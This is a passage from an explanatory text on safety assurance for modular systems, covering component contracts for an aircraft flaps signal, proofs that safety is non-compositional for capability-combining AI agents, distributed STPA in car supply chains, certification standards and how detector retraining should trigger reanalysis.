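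Engineers could reuse some of the 14 modules in every configuration. For example, the argument that the data network does not corrupt messages does not depend on which applications send them. But engineers have to argue again for each configuration that application A does not send application B an unsuitable value, because this depends on what A and B are. The problem with the "flaps extended" signal is of this second kind, since the network delivered the message correctly.

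### A contract for the flaps signal

Kelly's format for a contract lists the participants, the claims they matched, and the context and evidence they agree are consistent. The constructed contract below, with invented times, adapts this format to the flaps signal. It covers only whether a leading-edge flap could be in the exhaust, which is the only information the thrust reverser controller needs.

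| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Participants | Flap controller (provider) and thrust reverser controller (user) |
| Meaning | "Flap out" is true if any leading-edge flap is away from the up position, and false if all of them are up |
| Provider's timing guarantee | The signal changes within 0.1 seconds of the flaps |
| User's timing assumption | The change arrives within 0.2 seconds |
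| Unknown position | The provider sends "invalid" instead of an estimate |
| Context | Every phase of flight and lever position, with or without hydraulic pressure |
| Provider's assumption | The flap position sensors are within their limits |
| Evidence | Tests that move each flap separately, in all of these conditions |
| Changes | The provider repeats the tests after any change to how it produces the signal, and the user reports any new way of using it |

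The integrator has to check that the provider's guarantee satisfies the user's assumption. If the platform delivers messages within 0.05 seconds, the total delay is at most

0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 seconds,

which is less than 0.2. The user's figure should be the longest delay it can safely accept, not the delay its engineers would like. Kelly recommends stating limits in this way, because a stricter figure could exclude a supplier whose component is safe.

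This contract would stop the flap supplier from switching to the pilot's lever as the source of the signal. With that source, the signal would turn false as soon as the pilot moved the lever up, although the flaps take several seconds to retract and might not retract at all after a hydraulic failure. The supplier's tests would fail in both situations, so it would have to agree a new contract before making the switch.

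The supplier could still use a different type of flap sensor, provided the new ones passed the same tests, because the contract specifies what the signal means but not how the supplier produces it. Kelly similarly advises that references between modules should state the result a module needs, not how to achieve it.

Contracts can also cover properties that an interface document may leave out. The main example in Bate and Kelly's *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems* (2003) is a control loop that can become unstable if its timing varies too much. They recommend a contract between the loop's calculation component and the platform's scheduler that limits the delay and its variation. If an integrator later added an application that changed the schedule, engineers would know to check the loop again.

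For a learned component, the guarantee usually has to be statistical. The detector supplier could guarantee what the integrator checks before a release, namely that the detector gives 99.9% of adult pedestrians a score above 0.7 at 30 m in daylight. The new version that reached this score only at 18 m would then break the contract.

A contract still covers only the dependencies that somebody has found. Without a hazard analysis, the two companies might have signed a precise contract about the trailing-edge flaps but missed other dependencies.

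### Interactions need their own argument

Neither Kelly nor Bate and Kelly claim that sound modules are enough. Bate and Kelly describe safety as a property of the whole system and require separate modules for combined effects and emergent behaviour. They warn against confusing modular reasoning with modular behaviour. An argument can have separate parts even if the components it describes affect one another.

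Kelly's report includes a template for such an argument, written by C. H. Pygott. It covers interactions at start-up, at shutdown, in normal operation and when the aircraft changes from one mode to another. Two of its examples could happen without a fault:

- One component starts faster than another and receives no messages from it yet. It reports the slower one as failed, and the platform starts a replacement. If this happens repeatedly, the platform could use up its spare capacity before anything has actually broken.
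- An application that supplies data to the engine manager closes before the engine manager does, which could leave the engine to speed up uncontrolled.

The three steps for combining modules might not reveal either problem. These steps are used to find missing support and contradictions, but "A starts in one second" and "B starts in three seconds" can both be true and consistent with each other and still describe a dangerous combination.

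### The proof that safety is non-compositional

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a general version of this point for AI agents that combine capabilities, which are things a system can do, such as search a database or book a flight. Rules state which capabilities together make another one possible. Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set of capabilities is safe if it can't lead to a forbidden one.

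The smallest example has two agents. To make it concrete, suppose that the first can read customer records (*u*₁) and the second can send email outside the company (*u*₂). The forbidden capability *f* is leaking records to an outsider, which requires both:

{*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f*.

To test a set of capabilities, an engineer works out its closure, written cl. They start with the set, add the result of every rule whose conditions are all present, and repeat until nothing new appears. For the two agents, this gives

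cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}

cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}

cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

Each agent passes the test alone because it lacks a capability that the rule requires. Together they meet both conditions and can leak the records. Spera calls safety non-compositional because two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one, as they do here.

Leaking the records requires both capabilities. If either were enough, the agent that had it would have failed its own test. Separate tests can miss the danger only when a forbidden result requires several capabilities together.

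Spera presents the application to AI agents as the contribution and acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have long known that combining two sets of facts can lead to conclusions that neither supports alone, and security engineers have dealt for decades with attackers who combine individually harmless permissions.

Tests of separate components, however thorough, therefore can't in general guarantee that the platform is safe, and neither can tests of every pair. If a forbidden capability needs *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, and three agents each hold one, all three pairs pass but the full platform fails.

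The result shows that safe components can form an unsafe combination, and a single example is enough to prove this. It does not show how often such combinations occur, and many platforms may have none.

Spera also looked at 900 records of AI agents completing tasks with several tools and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more earlier capabilities together. The share was 47.4% in one data set and 36.5% in the other, and results from two more data sets are pending. These are ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a customer's profile and a list of flights to choose the best fare. The results show that the structure behind the proof is common in agents' work, but they don't show that it is often dangerous.

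### Why contracts can still work

Spera argues that better component design can't solve the problem, which is true if each designer ignores the other components. But the company could require the first agent to give records only to components that can't send anything outside. The second agent would then never receive the records, and the two could share a platform safely. This restriction is part of the first agent's design, though its designers would need to know about the second agent to see why it mattered.

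Spera distinguishes the proof from earlier work on contracts by pointing out that both components can keep their guarantees and still produce the forbidden result. This is a fair criticism of guarantees that don't mention the combination, but it doesn't apply to a contract written to prevent it.

The flaps case can be described in the same way:

- *u*₁: the signal can read "not extended" while a flap is moving.
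- *u*₂: the reversers can operate whenever the signal reads "not extended".
- *f*: exhaust can hit a flap.

The flap and reverser controllers are each harmless alone. The contract in the constructed example rules out *u*₁, apart from a delay of a fraction of a second, so the combination can no longer lead to *f*. More generally, a set of contracts prevents every known unsafe combination if it rules out at least one member of each.

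The word "known" matters here. Spera shows that engineers can test a whole group of agents by combining their capabilities and computing a single closure. With *n* capabilities and *m* rules that have up to *k* conditions each, this takes about *n* + *mk* steps. For 100 capabilities and 500 rules with three conditions each, that is

100 + 500 × 3 = 1,600 steps,

which a computer can do almost instantly. The difficulty is writing the rules. If nobody has recorded that reading records and sending email can lead to a leak, the test will pass.

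STPA could supply many of these rules, because a loss scenario describes conditions that together lead to a hazard. The closure test would then quickly show whether a new set of components brings back a known scenario. However, the test treats a capability as either present or absent, so engineers would have to translate distances, speeds and delays into that form. For example, the score passing 0.7 at 18 m is dangerous at 50 km/h but harmless at 30 km/h.

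One of Spera's other theorems is wrong. Spera claims that each added capability brings diminishing returns, and uses this to justify a simple method for choosing new capabilities. The two agents are a counterexample. Starting from nothing, adding *u*₁ or *u*₂ alone gives one capability, but adding both gives three. This mistake does not affect the main proof, which anybody can check by hand.

### Who can see enough to do the analysis

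Somebody has to find the dangerous combinations before anyone can write contracts against them. In the car industry, this is difficult because companies keep their designs private. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023), in *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, interviewed 14 safety experts with an average of 15 years in the industry about what suppliers can see:

| Statement | Experts who agreed |
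|---|---|
| Carmakers and suppliers do not have full technical transparency | 12 of 14 |
| A supplier of a subsystem does not receive the definition of the complete vehicle function | 12 of 14 |
| The supplier has access only to requirements and information relevant to its own part | 11 of 14 |
| The supplier usually lacks the full list of driving scenarios | 8 of 14 |

A supplier in this position can't carry out ordinary STPA. It can't identify hazards without knowing what the whole function does, and it can't draw a control structure that includes other companies' components. If it guesses how those components work, its analysis may be wrong.

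Nouri and colleagues therefore divide the work by level. The carmaker applies STPA to the complete function, treating it first as a single box that interacts with drivers, other road users and regulators. The results include safety requirements for the systems inside the box. Each supplier then carries out what they call Sub-STPA on its own part:

1. The supplier starts from the safety requirements it has received, instead of identifying losses and hazards.
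2. It draws a control structure of its own part only. Everything else appears as one block that provides inputs and receives outputs.
3. It identifies unsafe control actions as usual.
4. It looks for loss scenarios as usual, and turns them into requirements for the next level down.

For the pedestrian detector, the division could look like this. The example is constructed.

| Level | Who analyses it | Problem they find | Requirement they pass down |
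|---|---|---|---|
| Whole car | Carmaker | The car brakes too late for a pedestrian | Braking must start early enough for the car to stop |
| Automated driving system | Carmaker | The braking component receives a high score too late | 99.9% of adult pedestrians in daylight must score above 0.7 at 30 m |
| Detector | Detector supplier | The detector gives distant pedestrians low scores because the training images contain few of them | The training images must include enough distant pedestrians, and the supplier must test every new version at 30 m |

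The detector supplier doesn't have to show anyone its training images, and the carmaker doesn't have to reveal how the braking component works. Each requirement links to the one above it, so engineers can trace a change in the training data up to the hazard it might affect.

The result depends on the middle row. If the carmaker only required the detector to miss fewer than 1% of pedestrians, the supplier could do a thorough analysis of the wrong problem. Sub-STPA does not include comparing how the braking component and the speed planner use the score, so the carmaker would also need Fleming and Leveson's comparison of shared variables. The suppliers can't make that comparison because none of them can see how the other components use the score.

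Nouri and colleagues explained both methods to the 14 experts using a camera-based detector as an example. They sensibly hid the methods' names and didn't say which was the original. Eleven experts recommended Sub-STPA for a supplier of such a part, but nobody in the study had used it on a real product. All the experts came from Swedish industry, and two of the three researchers worked at Volvo Cars. The interviews are good evidence that the visibility problem exists, but they don't show as strongly that Sub-STPA solves it.

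The researchers also estimate that analysing the whole system would take a supplier about four times as much effort, because its diagram would contain eight elements instead of two. This estimate is based only on the number of elements and leaves out the carmaker's own analysis and the time needed to agree on requirements.

Requirements alone don't prevent two suppliers' detectors from missing the same people. The carmaker can test the detectors together, and it can also ask each supplier who collected and labelled its training data, without asking for the data itself.

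The method also needs an organisation at the top that is responsible for the whole function. A carmaker clearly has this role, but the rules for clinical alerts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs had no clinical owner.

### What aviation and vehicle standards ask of the integrator

Aviation guidance has long treated confirming functions together as a separate task from confirming each one. Kelly reports that ARINC 651, a 1991 industry document, divides certification of a modular platform into confirming the environment the platform provides, confirming each function, and confirming the functions together.

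The main guidance today is DO-297, which covers the development and certification of integrated modular avionics. *Best Practices for Developing Safe and Secure Modular Software* (Lim and Di Camillo, 2025) summarises it and two FAA circulars. One circular presents DO-297 as an acceptable way to get a platform approved, from development to installation. The other describes how developers can get credit for software components reused in later projects.

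This credit does not remove the integrator's responsibility. According to Lim and Di Camillo, safety standards require safety analysis at system level and certification activities in the context of the system in operation. Partitioning can let engineers verify some components independently, but an integrator may still have to certify a complete system made from several vendors' components. Lim and Di Camillo work for the software company LDRA Technology, and they summarize the standards rather than quote them.

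Aircraft must therefore undergo an analysis of the whole system, but the analysis does not have to use a method designed to find emergent failures, such as STPA. In 2024, the FAA still had no guidance for submissions based on STPA.

Vehicle standards are more explicit about hazards that arise without a fault. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because the intended function is not good enough, even if nothing malfunctions. Nouri and colleagues report that both ISO 21448 and United Nations Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping recommend STPA.

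Nouri and colleagues found no instructions for sharing the analysis between companies in ISO 21448, the *STPA Handbook* or the US road safety agency's guidance. SAE J3187, a document on STPA for vehicles, distinguishes the vehicle from its systems and subsystems, but suggests fault trees or FMEA for the subsystems. A supplier that followed this advice would look for breakdowns in the subsystems, but a learned detector there can cause a hazard without breaking down.

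For machine learning, the Safety Critical Systems Club, an industry network, has published voluntary guidance, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022). It sets objectives at three levels: the computation that turns an input into an output, the architecture that connects computations, and the whole platform, where interacting items have their own objectives. Developers are expected to provide evidence that they have met each objective. The club's working group says the objectives are not yet "proven through use" and leaves detailed certification questions to each industry.

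### What a model update should trigger

Kelly classifies changes by how far they spread through the safety case. A local change affects one module, a non-local change affects several, and an architectural change could affect most of them. For the pedestrian detector, the classes could work as follows:

| Change | Class | What the integrator reopens |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the detector, and tests show that it keeps every contract | Local | The argument for the detector |
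| After retraining, scores pass 0.7 at 18 m instead of 30 m | Non-local | The arguments for the detector and for interactions, then those for the braking component and speed planner if they lose an assurance they rely on |
| The integrator changes how the platform manages memory | Architectural | Potentially every argument |

Engineers can't tell whether a retraining is local or non-local until they have tested the new version. The integrator should therefore treat every retraining as non-local until the contract tests show otherwise.

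Even a version that passes its contract tests may cause trouble, because another component may depend on behavior that no contract mentions, such as the old detector's inflated scores. The integrator therefore also needs to test the complete car.

Contracts can still save a lot of work. Suppose ten suppliers each update their component four times a year, making 40 updates in total. Ten components form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair after each update would take 40 × 45 = 1,800 comparisons a year. Comparing only the updated component with the other nine would take 40 × 9 = 360. If three-quarters of the updates passed their contract tests and the integrator accepted those without further comparison, 90 comparisons would remain, along with 40 tests of the complete car.
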